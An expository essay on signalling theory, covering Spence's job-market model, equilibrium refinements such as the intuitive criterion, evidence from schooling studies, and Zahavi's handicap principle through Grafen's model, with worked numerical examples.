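# The handicap principle and the hiding of advantages: how costly signals separate types, and when concealing strength pays

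## Signals about hidden qualities: the basic terms

Signalling theory is the study of how a party's behaviour reveals or conceals facts about it that others cannot observe directly. Economists and biologists both took it up in the 1970s. In *Signalling*, a survey of the economic side, Kreps and Sobel (1994) list applications including warranties on used cars, insurance contracts, demands in lawsuits and the antlers of deer. The deer example comes from the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in 1975 that a stag with outsized antlers shows its fitness by surviving with the handicap. The theory also covers the reverse case, in which a party does better by hiding a real strength.

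Suppose a job applicant is abler than an employer can tell by meeting her, and she wants the employer to know it. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) points out that the employer may not find out how productive she is until long after hiring her, because the job takes time to learn and the contract may rule out an early change of terms. Hiring her is like buying a lottery ticket, and the employer will pay only what the ticket seems to be worth. If a course of study would convince the employer that she is one of the abler applicants, she may well pay for it.

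*Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2018) describes an imaginary meet for the best high-school swimmers. Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion well past his prime, has entered without his name being announced, though he can leak it to the press. He keeps quiet because, if his name got out, the others would train harder, he would have to work harder too, and his chance of winning would fall.

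Both of these people have a good quality that nobody else can see. One wants to reveal it and the other wants to hide it, because of who is watching and what the watcher would do if they knew.

### Types, signals and beliefs

The standard model has two parties, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something about itself that the receiver does not, such as an applicant's ability, an army's strength, a bidder's budget or a nestling's hunger. This private information is the sender's type. The sender acts first, and its act is the signal. The receiver sees the signal and responds. How well each side does can depend on the type, the signal and the response.

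Spence used the word "signal" only for observable traits that a sender can alter, such as education. He called those the sender cannot alter "indices", a distinction he borrowed from Robert Jervis's work on international relations. Age is an index because people cannot control it, even though it changes. A sender does not have to intend to communicate for a trait to be a signal. Spence's applicant may study only to earn more, and the employer can still learn something from it.

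The receiver starts with a prior belief, which is a probability for each type, and revises it using Bayes' rule after seeing the act. Suppose that 40 of every 100 applicants are able, and that 90% of the able ones and 20% of the others take a certain degree.

| | Able | Less able | All | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| With the degree | 36 | 12 | 48 | 75% |
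| Without it | 4 | 48 | 52 | about 8% |

An employer who sees the degree should raise the probability that its holder is able from 40% to 75%, which is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 0.36 / 0.48. The probability rises because 90% of able people take the degree and only 20% of the others do. If 90% of both groups took it, the employer would learn nothing from seeing it, since 40% of graduates would be able, the same as in the whole population.

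### Three kinds of equilibrium

The table takes the applicants' behaviour as given, but applicants make their choices based on what they expect employers to conclude, and employers draw their conclusions from those choices. An equilibrium is a state in which the choices and conclusions are consistent with each other. Spence thought of it as a loop: employers' beliefs set wages, wages shape applicants' decisions about education, and in equilibrium the people who are then hired bear out the beliefs.

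The usual formal version is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives its three conditions for signalling games. Each type of sender chooses a signal that is best for it, given how the receiver will respond to each signal. After any signal that some type sends, the receiver forms its belief by Bayes' rule and chooses a best response to that belief. After a signal that no type sends, the receiver's response must still be a best response to some belief.

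Such equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, each type acts differently, so the act reveals the type. For example, all 40 able applicants take the degree and none of the 60 others do. In a pooling equilibrium, everyone acts alike, so the employer's estimate that any given applicant is able stays at 40%. Partly separating equilibria lie in between. If all 40 able applicants and 20 of the others take the degree, two-thirds of graduates are able and nobody without the degree is.

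The types and costs alone do not determine which of these comes about. In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Every worker earns what the employer expects her to be worth. For a less able worker, *y* units of education cost *y*, but for an able worker they cost only *y*/2. Separation is possible only because of this difference in cost. With the same 40–60 split, suppose the employer assumes that anyone with at least 1.5 units of education is able.

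- If the employer also takes everyone below 1.5 to be less able, the wages are 2 and 1. An able applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying, so she studies. A less able one would net 0.5, so he does not. The types separate.
- If the employer takes people below 1.5 to be an average mix, they earn 1.4. Now even the able applicant does better without the education, nobody studies, and the types pool.

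The same numbers also allow a partly separating outcome. If the educational requirement is two-thirds of a unit, and all the able applicants and a third of the less able meet it, graduates are worth 1.67 on average. A less able graduate nets 1.67 − 0.67 = 1, which is what he would earn without studying, so he is indifferent between the two. In general, a type will randomise only if its options are equally good.

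Biologists often call an equilibrium with this kind of randomising a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, describe one between a parent and its young. Needy offspring always beg, healthy ones sometimes do, and the parent gives food in response to only some of the begging. Signals can also carry partial information without any randomising, when two types always act alike and a third acts differently. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* treats deceptive mimicry this way, with the mimic and its model sharing one signal while other senders use their own.

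### Acts that nobody takes

In the pooling case above, nobody has 1.5 units of education, so the employer can't use Bayes' rule to work out the probability that someone with that much education is able. The calculation would divide the number of able people with that education by the number of all people with it, which is zero over zero. Spence's employer can therefore believe anything about such people, because it will never meet one and so will never see data that contradicts its belief.

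This matters because beliefs about acts that nobody takes can still influence what people do. Suppose the employer is sure that anyone with less than 0.3 units of education is less able. Then everyone acquires 0.3 units, including the less able, who net 1.1 with the education and would get 1 without it. The requirement doesn't separate the two groups, yet it can last indefinitely because nobody turns up with less education to prove the belief wrong. Spence noted that such a useless prerequisite could persist even if education cost both groups the same.

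The third condition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium prevents a receiver from deterring a signal with a threat it would never want to carry out, such as blowing up the world, in Kreps and Sobel's example. But the receiver can still threaten "with beliefs", as they put it, by assuming the worst about anyone who does something unexpected. Game theorists have therefore proposed further restrictions. The best known, the intuitive criterion, bars the receiver from attributing an unexpected act to a type that would lose by it whatever the receiver concluded. This rules out the pooling equilibrium in which nobody studies and everyone earns 1.4. A less able applicant who acquired 0.8 units of education would end up with at most 1.2, while an able one could reach 1.6, so the employer should conclude that anyone who acquires that much is able.

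Not everyone accepts this style of argument, which depends on the receiver interpreting a deviation as a message from the sender. Wolitzky describes alternatives. One assumes that the receiver sees signals with some noise, so that no observation is ever unexpected. Another models how senders and receivers learn, with senders trying every signal along the way.

### Evolutionary stability

Animals need not calculate any of this, and biologists use a test that does not assume they do. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, replaced the satisfaction of desires with fitness, meaning the contribution to reproductive success, and asked which strategies a population would keep under mutation and selection. Write E(J, I) for the expected fitness of an animal that plays strategy J against one that plays I. Strategy I is an evolutionarily stable strategy,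 or ESS, if for every alternative J either

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

When almost everyone plays I, a rare mutant meets almost only I-players, so the first condition keeps it from spreading. The second condition covers mutants that do as well against I as I does against itself. They increase by drift until they begin to meet one another, and in those meetings they do worse than I-players do against them.

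Maynard Smith's main example is a contest in which two animals display at each other, without fighting, until one gives up. The winner gains *v*, and both animals lose more the longer the contest lasts. The stable strategy is to stay for a random time drawn from an exponential distribution, so most contests are short and a few are very long. Either each animal varies its staying time from one contest to the next, or the population is a mixture of animals with different fixed times. A single staying time shared by every animal is not stable, because a mutant that stays slightly longer wins every time. If the loss from staying that long is more than half of *v*, a mutant that leaves at once also does better.

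In an ESS, a receiver's "belief" is just an inherited way of responding to a signal, and selection acts on how much that response benefits the receiver. The ESS test shows whether a population would stay in a given state, but not whether it would ever reach that state. This limit comes up repeatedly in the biology of signals, and it is why Kane and Zollman simulated evolving populations.

### Judges and rivals

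The employer in Spence's model is a judge, which gives more to senders it believes to be of higher type. Mates, lenders and business partners are often in the same position. For a parent with food to share, the "higher" type is the needier one. Every sender facing such a judge would like to pass for the highest type, whatever its true type, and so is tempted to bluff, that is, to act as a higher type would. The main problem for the theory is to explain what keeps bluffing in check.

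A rival wants the same prize as the sender and responds with effort. In the model of Denter and colleagues, a newcomer of unknown talent competes with an incumbent whose talent everyone knows, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined effort. If the incumbent knows the newcomer's talent, it tries hardest against an equal. It can relax against someone much weaker, and it has little reason to try against someone much stronger. The newcomer gains whenever the incumbent tries less, so every type of newcomer would like to pass for the type that provokes the least effort. Depending on the incumbent's talent, that may be the strongest type or the weakest, so a newcomer may be tempted either to bluff or to sandbag, which means acting weak when strong.

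Maynard Smith had reached a related conclusion about the display contest. An animal would gain nothing by showing how long it meant to stay, because an opponent that learned the animal was about to leave could wait. He therefore expected animals to display at a steady intensity until they quit, and he cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by Simpson, which found no consistent difference between eventual winners and losers until close to the end. This argument concerns intentions and does not directly apply to strength. Maynard Smith treated the pushing matches of deer separately, because the larger and healthier animal wins them and the contest reveals its strength.

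Judge and rival are different roles, and one act can reach both at once. When Barack Obama gave the keynote speech at the 2004 Democratic convention, he was running for the Senate in Illinois, and voters were his judges. Denter and colleagues note that his party also hoped the speech would deter strong Republicans from entering the race.

### Having an advantage to hide while behind

A weaker party can also have a strength to hide. An outnumbered army may have a reserve behind a hill. A swimmer who is slower than the favourite over most of the race may have a finishing sprint that nobody has seen, and a small company may know something about the market that its large competitor does not. In each case, others know that the party is weaker overall but don't know about its one strength. That strength is a hidden advantage, and in the theory it is the party's type.

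A runner with a hidden sprint might keep quiet about it because a rival's effort depends on how close the race looks. A favourite who believes the race is won will coast. Learning of the sprint makes the race look closer, and runners try hardest in a close race. The exception is a sprint so strong that revealing it would turn the favourite into a hopeless outsider, who could then give up.

Hiding a reserve achieves less against a rival who knows that outnumbered armies often keep one, because the rival will already have allowed for it. The hiding party must also behave just as it would if it had nothing to hide, because concealment is a form of pooling and fails as soon as the types act differently. The army with a reserve behind the hill may therefore have to leave it there while the front line gives way.

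## How a costly signal separates able from less able senders

In Spence's basic example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able worker 1, however long they study. Education can therefore raise pay only by changing what the employer infers about a worker's ability. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker ½, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

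The requirement of 1.5 units that separated the two groups earlier was only one of many that would have worked. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *r* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody has a reason to choose any amount other than zero or *r*, because the extra units would cost something and change nothing. The groups separate if neither wants to do what the other does:

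- A less able worker earns 1 without education and would net 2 − *r* with it. He stays away if *r* is more than 1.
- An able worker nets 2 − *r*/2 with the education and 1 without it. She studies if *r* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates them. At exactly 1 the less able worker is indifferent, and economists usually assume that he doesn't meet the requirement. The able worker nets 1.5 at that point, the most she can get in any separating equilibrium. As *r* rises towards 2, the cost of proving her ability approaches the extra pay she gets for it, and her net pay falls towards 1.

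Nobody in this model checks credentials or punishes liars. A less able worker is free to take the course, and the employer would believe him if he did. But at a requirement of 1.5, the course would cost him 1.5 and raise his wage by only 1, so his cost of cheating is a net loss of 0.5. The equilibrium cost of the signal is the 0.75 that the able worker pays. The two costs are separate, since at a requirement of 1 the cost of cheating is zero but the able worker still pays 0.5.

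### Single crossing

Single crossing generalizes Spence's assumption that education costs the able less. It requires the cost of each further unit to fall as ability rises. If *y* units cost a worker of ability θ an amount *c*(*y*, θ), the condition is ∂²*c*/∂*y*∂θ < 0. In Spence's example *c* = *y*/θ, so a further unit costs 1 for a worker with θ = 1 and ½ for a worker with θ = 2. The name comes from a graph of wages against education. A line joining combinations that a worker finds equally good has a slope of 1 for the less able and ½ for the able, so two such lines, one for each type, can cross only once.

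To see why separation needs a condition like this, suppose that able workers choose *y*₂ units and earn *w*₂, while less able workers choose *y*₁ and earn *w*₁. If neither group wants to switch, then

*c*(*y*₂, able) − *c*(*y*₁, able) ≤ *w*₂ − *w*₁ ≤ *c*(*y*₂, less able) − *c*(*y*₁, less able).

The wage gap must be at least as large as the cost of the extra education to the able, but no larger than its cost to the less able. If the cost is the same for both groups, the wage gap must equal it, so the groups can act differently only if everyone is indifferent. For example, if an education level of *y* costs everyone *y* and the wage gap is 1, everybody would meet a requirement below 1 and nobody would meet one above it. Eric Rasmusen's lecture slides on signalling (2006) call the equal-cost case "expensive talk". If education cost the less able less than the able, separation would be impossible.

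The least an able worker can spend to separate herself depends on the ratio of the two groups' signaling costs, not on how expensive the signal is overall. Spence also worked out the case where *y* units of education cost the less able *a*₁*y* and the able *a*₂*y*. Requirements between 1/*a*₁ and 1/*a*₂ then separate the groups, and the lowest of them costs an able worker *a*₂/*a*₁. If education becomes twice as hard for everyone, so that a unit costs 2 and 1 instead of 1 and ½, the lowest separating requirement halves and she still spends 0.5. If each unit instead costs the able 90% of what it costs the less able, she spends 0.9 and nets only 1.1. A signal that costs the two groups nearly the same can still separate them, but the able then spend almost their whole premium on it.

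Spence stressed that a difference in cost is necessary but not sufficient for a signal to separate workers by ability. If workers could take only one or three units of education, a less able worker would lose nothing by taking one, and three would cost even the able more than they gained. The cost difference must also relate to the ability the job requires. A course that is easy for people who are good at one job may not help an employer judge applicants for another.

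A signal that costs everyone the same can still separate types if high types gain more from sending it. Holdahl and Wu (2021), in *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms*, studied a population whose members pair off to mate or forage, using the painful tattoos of Polynesian warriors as their example. Every signaller pays the same cost, *K*, and signallers pair with one another. In one of their simulations, a high type reproduces at a rate of 1.15 with a high partner and 0.90 with a low one, a gain of 0.25. The rates for a low type are 0.85 and 0.80, a gain of only 0.05. Any *K* between 0.05 and 0.25, such as 0.1, would therefore separate the types, because only high types would gain more than the signal costs.

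This is single crossing again, except that the senders differ in benefit instead of cost, so a signal can be honest even when it costs both types the same. The biologist Alan Grafen later built his model of animal displays on a similar condition. In Spence's market, the workers must differ in their costs, because a wage of 2 is worth the same to both kinds of worker.

Real signals separate people less cleanly. Spence expected random differences in signalling costs to blur the separation, since some able people find study hard and some less able people find it easy. *Making Talk Cheap*, a 2025 study of a labour market in which workers bid for jobs, still found a correlation of 0.55 between workers' signals and their estimated ability in the period before language models made such signals easy to produce.

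### Many equilibria and the intuitive criterion

Every requirement between 1 and 2 gives a separating equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Each of the two pooling equilibria described earlier also belongs to a family of similar equilibria. If a share *q* of workers are able, the average worker is worth 1 + *q*.

- Nobody studies if the employer takes people below *r* to be an average mix and *r* is at least 2(1 − *q*). An able worker who met the requirement would net no more than the 1 + *q* she already earns.
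- Everybody studies if the employer takes people below *r* to be less able and *r* is at most *q*. Even a less able worker would rather net 1 + *q* − *r* than earn 1.

Spence used this to explain how groups with the same abilities and costs could end up in different positions even if employers are not prejudiced. If employers can see whether an applicant is a man or a woman, they may hold separate beliefs about each. Suppose they require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. Able men then net 1.45 and able women 1.05, and employers' experience with the people they hire confirms both beliefs. Alternatively, education could separate able from less able men while all women chose the same level and earned the same wage, in which case less able women would earn more than less able men.

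Signaling can still have more than one equilibrium when schools design the signal. In the model of *Signaling Design* (2025), schools publicly commit to a fee and to a rule that converts students' effort into a signal for employers. Even a monopoly school's policy can differ between equilibria.

The intuitive criterion, used above to rule out one pooling equilibrium, comes from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). According to a teaching handout, *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), an equilibrium fails the criterion if exactly one type of sender could strictly gain from some unexpected act, and would gain once the receiver recognised that type.

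The criterion also rules out most of the separating equilibria. Suppose the requirement is 1.5 units of education, so that able workers net 1.25, and an applicant has only 1.1. A less able worker could get at most 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 with that amount, less than the 1 he earns without education. An able worker would net 1.45 if the employer recognised her as able. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is able, and once employers reason like this, no able worker will acquire 1.5 units. The same reasoning rules out every requirement above 1, because there is always a smaller amount that would still leave a less able worker worse off than having no education.

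The signal cannot fall below 1 unit and still separate the two types. A less able worker would gain from acquiring 0.9 units if the employer took him for able, so the employer can reasonably doubt that anyone with 0.9 units is able.

The pooling equilibria fail too. When nobody studies and everyone earns 1 + *q*, any amount of education between 1 − *q* and 2(1 − *q*) would benefit only an able worker, and a similar range exists when everyone meets a useless requirement. Only the separating outcome with the least education remains, in which the less able get none and the able get one unit. Economists call it the Riley outcome, after John Riley.

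This conclusion is hard to accept when nearly everyone is able. With *q* = 0.9, the pooled wage is 1.9. An able worker who got 0.15 units of education would net 1.925 if the employer recognised her as able, while a less able worker who did the same would net at most 1.85. By the criterion, the employer must therefore believe that anyone with 0.15 units is able. But if all the able workers got this education, the employer would conclude that anyone without it was less able and pay them 1. The less able would then want the 0.15 units too, because they could net 1.85 instead of 1. The test compares each deviation with the old pooled wage, although that wage would not survive if all the able workers deviated. It also selects an outcome in which the able net 1.5 instead of 1.9.

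Game theorists disagree about what to do here. Eső and Schummer (2008), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, defend the Riley outcome on other grounds. They call a deviation credible if exactly one set of types would gain from it under every belief the receiver could hold about that set, and they show that only the Riley outcome is immune to credible deviations in a broad class of signalling games. Their result also supports D1, a stronger criterion from Cho and Kreps that selects the same outcome in these games. Cai, Riley and Ye (2006), in *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, let several nearby types deviate together. They consider it a merit of their test that it doesn't select separation where separation makes no sense.

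### Who loses

Less able workers always lose from separation, because they earn 1 instead of the pooled wage of 1 + *q*, where *q* is the share of able workers. Able workers net 1.5 at the lowest requirement that separates the two groups, so they gain only if *q* is below one half.

| Share who are able | Everyone, if pooled | Less able, if separated | Able, if separated | Average, if separated |
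|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.40 |

The average falls by *q*/2 in each case, the amount spent on education. When 80% of workers are able, both groups would prefer to have no signal. With other education costs, the able can gain only if *q* is less than 1 − *a*₂/*a*₁, so they can benefit over a wider range of *q* when education is much easier for them than for the less able.

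If an able worker skips the education, the employer takes her for less able and pays her 1, so she studies even if she would prefer that nobody did. Spence noted that groups of workers might profit by agreeing to stop signaling. The education needed to separate the groups doesn't depend on the share of workers who are less able. Even if only 1 worker in 100 is less able, the other 99 each pay at least 0.5 to avoid being mistaken for him. In Holdahl and Wu's model, high types eventually take over with or without the signal, and a population that still signals at that point grows more slowly than one that never did.

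The example makes signalling look more wasteful than it would be in a real labour market, because it assumes that output is the same whether or not the employer can tell workers apart. Spence conceded that sorting may itself be valuable. Rasmusen's slides list, among other benefits, that sorting helps employers match workers with suitable jobs, and that workers may acquire more ability if they can later prove it. These gains could justify a requirement of 1, but not one of 1.5, which sorts workers no better and costs the able ones 50% more.

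### Evidence from schooling

Spence's theory is the main rival to the human-capital theory, in which schooling raises pay by making people more productive. The two are hard to tell apart because both imply that people with more schooling earn more. Rasmusen summarises three objections that Layard and Psacharopoulos raised against signalling in 1974. Dropouts earned as high a return on their education as graduates did. Wage gaps between education levels widened with age, although employers ought to rely less on a signal once they have watched someone work. Employers also made little use of tests, which are much cheaper than years of education.

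The second objection suggests a test. If schooling works partly as a signal, some of its effect on pay should fade as employers learn how able workers are. Comparing wage gaps by age can't show this, because people who choose more schooling differ in other ways, and the value of their skills may change with experience. *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) gets better evidence from a school reform in Norway. Between 1960 and 1975, the country's 732 municipalities raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times. Two boys of similar ability could therefore leave school with different amounts of education because of where and when they were born. The study followed the earnings of 718,237 men born between 1950 and 1980.

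What researchers can learn from the reform depends on whether employers knew about it. An employer who knows that a law kept a young man in school should not take the extra schooling as a sign of ability, and will pay only for what it added to his productivity. An employer who doesn't know will also pay for the ability that the schooling seems to show. Aryal and colleagues assumed that employers knew when the reform had reached the largest municipality in each local labour market, but not when it had reached the smaller ones, which had 3,500 inhabitants on average.

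For men from the smaller places, an extra year of schooling raised earnings by an estimated 19.8% at the start of their careers. The effect fell steeply over the first five years and settled at about 5.5%. For men from the main towns, it averaged 8.8% and showed no clear trend. This would be expected if employers first treat schooling as a signal of ability and then learn from experience. By the fifth year, according to the estimates, employers gave the original signal a weight of 16% in judging ability. Over a whole career, the extra year gave the worker a return of 7.9% a year, compared with 5.4% if only productivity counted, so about 70% of the private return came from productivity and 30% from signalling.

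The split depends on the assumption about what employers knew, which Aryal and colleagues inferred from the size of the towns and the lack of public records. It also comes from men whom a law kept in school for up to two more years, so the share for a university degree could be quite different. Still, the result counts against both extreme positions, because schooling made these men more productive and employers also paid for it as a sign of something else.

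Other economists have studied credentials instead of years in school. A diploma itself cannot make anyone more productive, so *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compared American students who had barely passed their school exit exams with others who had barely failed. The two groups should be about equally productive, so any gap in pay should come from the diploma. Estimates for Florida and Texas, released in 2010, put the diploma's effect on pay within 1% of zero and ruled out anything above roughly 7%. Employers may have had better information from interviews and references, or may have discounted the diploma because applicants often lied about having one.

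Studies of the GED, an equivalency certificate for people who left high school early, have had mixed results. Pass marks once differed between states, so the same score could earn the certificate in one state but not in another. Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, used these differences to estimate the certificate's effect on earnings. They found that it raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19% but had no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts. Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared people with the same scores before and after Texas raised its pass mark in 1997, and found no benefit from the certificate. They suspected that the low standard Texas had kept for years partly explained this. That would fit the theory, because a certificate that almost anyone can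 get is weak evidence of its holder's ability.

Even a clear effect of a diploma on pay would not settle the dispute between the two theories. Graetz (2021), in *On the interpretation of diploma wage effects estimated by regression discontinuity designs*, shows that such an effect is evidence that employers lack information, but not of which information they lack. The diploma might signal talent that its holder always had, as in Spence's example, or human capital in the form of knowledge she gained at school.

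The value of a credential may also change as more people obtain it. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026) reports that in India, where college places expanded rapidly, education still paid on average, but the wage premium for graduates shrank where expansion was more intense. The wage data could not show whether colleges had admitted weaker students or taught less well, though a further check pointed towards college quality. In Spence's separating equilibrium, only able people obtain the degree, so the premium would not depend on how many do. If the premium shrank because colleges admitted weaker students, the degree would no longer be keeping out the less able.

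## The handicap principle in biology, from Zahavi to Grafen

Two years after Spence's paper, Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea to explain why some animals have ornaments that endanger them. A peacock's plumes make him easier for predators to see and slow his escape, so natural selection ought to have shortened them. Darwin argued that such ornaments last because females prefer males that have them, but he could not explain the preference. Ronald Fisher suggested in 1930 that the preference could sustain itself. Once many females like long tails, a female who mates with a long-tailed male has sons that other females will want, even if tail length is no longer related to health.

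In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) rejected Fisher's explanation of male ornaments. He argued that females also judge males by voice, colour and movement, and that a female who kept choosing by an uninformative ornament would end up with a worse mate than one who ignored it. He proposed that the ornament attracts females because it endangers the male. A male who has reached breeding age with a long tail has survived a test that gets harder as the tail gets longer.

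Suppose that half the young males are strong, and that 90% of strong males and 70% of weak ones live to breed if they have short tails. About 56% of short-tailed adults are then strong. If long tails cut survival to 60% for strong males and 20% for weak ones, 75% of long-tailed adults are strong, so a female looking for a strong mate should choose one of them. This works even if males don't adjust their tails to their strength, because predators kill more of the weak long-tailed males than the strong ones.

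Zahavi also thought that the form of a handicap should match the quality that matters to the chooser. Kittiwakes, for example, fight fiercely for nest sites at the centre of the colony, even though their cliffs are fairly safe from predators and many well-protected sites stand empty. He suggested that a bird that wins a central site shows its mate that it can compete for food. He presented this and his other cases as possible interpretations of known facts, and wrote that they did not prove the principle.

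### Early objections

In a 1997 interview (Web of Stories, *Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle*), Maynard Smith recalled persuading Zahavi to write the paper. People were discussing the idea at meetings, and Maynard Smith wanted a published version that biologists could examine in detail. He was also one of the first to attack it, arguing that a female who chooses a handicapped male may get good genes for her young, but her sons also inherit the handicap.

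In *Sexual Selection and the Handicap Principle* (1976), Maynard Smith simulated a population with three genes to find out which effect was larger. One gene improved survival in both sexes, one gave males a long tail, and one made females mate only with long-tailed males. He made only 1 in 1,000 females choosy at the start, so that long-tailed males had almost no mating advantage and Fisher's process could not begin. Both the tail and the preference for it became rarer over a wide range of costs and benefits.

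When Maynard Smith began with 20% of females choosy, both the long tail and the preference for it could spread, provided that the tail did not reduce survival by much more than a fifth. But they spread through Fisher's process, which worked best when the tail did not reduce survival at all. The handicap principle did work in a variant where sons did not inherit their fathers' tails, as long as the tail reduced survival by a larger proportion in weak males than in strong ones. If the proportion is the same for both, long-tailed survivors are no stronger on average than short-tailed ones. Maynard Smith considered this variant special pleading, though he added that some other change in the assumptions might rescue the idea.

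According to *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea by Penn and Számadó (2019), other early models gave Zahavi no more support. They also cite Richard Dawkins, who objected in 1976 that Zahavi's logic should lead to males with only one leg and one eye. An ornament can spread despite lowering survival if it increases matings enough to compensate, but Zahavi seemed to be claiming that it spreads because it lowers survival.

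### How Zahavi's claim changed

Zahavi (1977), in *The Cost of Honesty*, replied to the modellers with a short letter that changed the mechanism. He now supposed that every male has the ornament and that its size depends on his condition. Young or weak deer, for example, grow small antlers or none. He also thought it reasonable that an ornament of a given size burdens a high-quality male less than a low-quality one. A male who grew an ornament too large for his condition would die of it, while the others might be burdened very little.

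In one of Zahavi's examples, a marker kills any animal with a certain inferior combination of genes but only slightly harms the others. A potential mate can trust the marker completely, because any animal that survives with it lacks that combination. The signal does little harm in equilibrium because cheating would be fatal, whereas in 1975 he had emphasized the harm that honest males suffer.

Zahavi's later work put more and more weight on waste and did not pursue the idea that honesty might require little of it. Penn and Számadó trace this development up to *The Handicap Principle*, the 1997 book he wrote with Avishag Zahavi. The Zahavis state there that an animal shows it has plenty by wasting some of it, and that this waste makes the advertisement reliable. They attribute this to a separate process, "signal selection", which favours waste while ordinary natural selection favours efficiency.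 Penn and Számadó object that the Zahavis never explained how signal selection would work.

By then the principle combined three claims that need separate arguments:

- Signals are costly. This is a claim about what senders give up, such as energy or safety. A bird's song may be costly only because it has to carry a long way, which has nothing to do with honesty.
- Signals are honest because they are costly. This means that low-quality senders would copy the signal if it were free. The lethal marker fits the claim, even though the animals that carry it pay almost nothing.
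- Signals must be wasteful. On this view a cheaper signal would not be believed, so senders have to spend more than it would otherwise take to get the message across.

The word "waste" is also ambiguous. A peacock's plumes are wasteful compared with a world in which peahens could see his quality directly, as education is in Spence's market. But because peahens can't see it directly, a male without plumes would father fewer young, so he benefits from growing them.

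The 1977 version got a mixed reception. Nur and Hasson showed in 1984 how the best ornament size could increase with a male's condition. Mark Kirkpatrick included such ornaments in his 1986 genetic models but still concluded that the handicap mechanism does not work. Pomiankowski (1987), in *Sexual Selection*, found that it does work under certain conditions, for example when the ornament directly reveals whether a male has good genes. Even then, the handicap principle could not by itself start the process while the ornament was rare.

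### Grafen's model

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, set the genetics aside and treated the problem as a game. Each male has a quality *q* that females cannot see and he cannot change. He displays at a level *a*, from which females infer that his quality is *p*. Males do better the higher *p* is, while females do best when *p* equals *q*. Selection can produce any rule linking a male's display to his quality, so a weak male can make the same display as a strong one. Grafen called this the "strategic choice" reading of Zahavi. He distinguished it from the "revealing handicap", in which males perform a task whose result they cannot fake, just as a race shows which athletes are fit.

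In his worked example, *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives a male's basic chance of survival. Displaying at level *a* changes that chance to *q*^*a*, so a male with *q* = 0.5 survives half the time at level 1 and a quarter of the time at level 2. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to *p*^*r*. The exponent *r* measures how choosy females are, and *r* = 3 is roughly equivalent to each female taking the best of four males. His fitness is therefore

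*w* = *p*^*r* · *q*^*a*.

The equilibrium display follows in four steps.

1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: ln *w* = *r* ln *p* + *a* ln *q*. Because *q* is less than 1, ln *q* is negative, and each further unit of display lowers ln *w* by −ln *q*.
2. Females infer quality from the display by some rule *P*(*a*). At a male's best display a small change gains him nothing, so the derivative is zero: *r* *P*′(*a*)/*P*(*a*) + ln *q* = 0.
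3. In equilibrium females infer correctly, so *P*(*a*) = *q*. Substituting *P*(*a*) for *q* gives *r* *P*′(*a*)/*P*(*a*) = −ln *P*(*a*). This means that ln *P*(*a*) shrinks towards zero at the constant rate 1/*r*. If the worst male has quality *q*₀ and displays at *a*₀, then ln *P*(*a*) = ln *q*₀ · e^(−(*a* − *a*₀)/*r*).
4. Writing *q* for *P*(*a*) again and solving for *a* gives

*a*(*q*) = *a*₀ − *r* ln(ln *q* / ln *q*₀).

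The worst male displays at the lowest level available. If he displayed more, he could cut back without being judged any worse, because females already correctly take him for the worst. The less able worker gets no education in the Riley outcome for the same reason. This argument depends on how females respond to a display that no male makes. Grafen assumed that females sometimes misperceive displays slightly, and so respond to an unfamiliar display as they would to the nearest familiar one.

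Let the worst male have *q*₀ = 0.2 and display at *a*₀ = 2, and let *r* = 3. (Grafen's figures start the display at 1, which would lower every display calculated here by 1.) For a male with *q* = 0.4, ln *q* is −0.916 and ln *q*₀ is −1.609. Their ratio is 0.569, the logarithm of the ratio is −0.563, and the display is 2 + 3 × 0.563 = 3.69. For *q* = 0.6, the ratio is 0.317 and the display is 5.44.

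| Quality *q* | Display *a* | Chance of survival | Mates if he survives (relative) | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.0003 |
| 0.4 | 3.69 | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.0022 |
| 0.6 | 5.44 | 0.062 | 0.216 | 0.0134 |
| 0.8 | 7.93 | 0.171 | 0.512 | 0.0873 |

Males of each quality produce a different display, so this is a separating equilibrium. A higher-quality male has higher fitness, but he is not always more likely to survive. The male with *q* = 0.4 is less likely to survive than the worst male, because the display that shows he is better reduces his chance of survival so much.

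### Why copying does not pay

If the male with *q* = 0.4 displays at 5.44 instead of 3.69, females take him for a 0.6, and he gets 3.4 times as many mates if he survives. But his chance of surviving falls by a factor of five, from 3.4% to 0.7%, so his fitness drops by about a third. The male who really has *q* = 0.6 gets the same 3.4-fold increase from the higher display, but his chance of surviving falls only by a factor of about 2.4. He would lose about a quarter of his fitness by dropping to the lower display.

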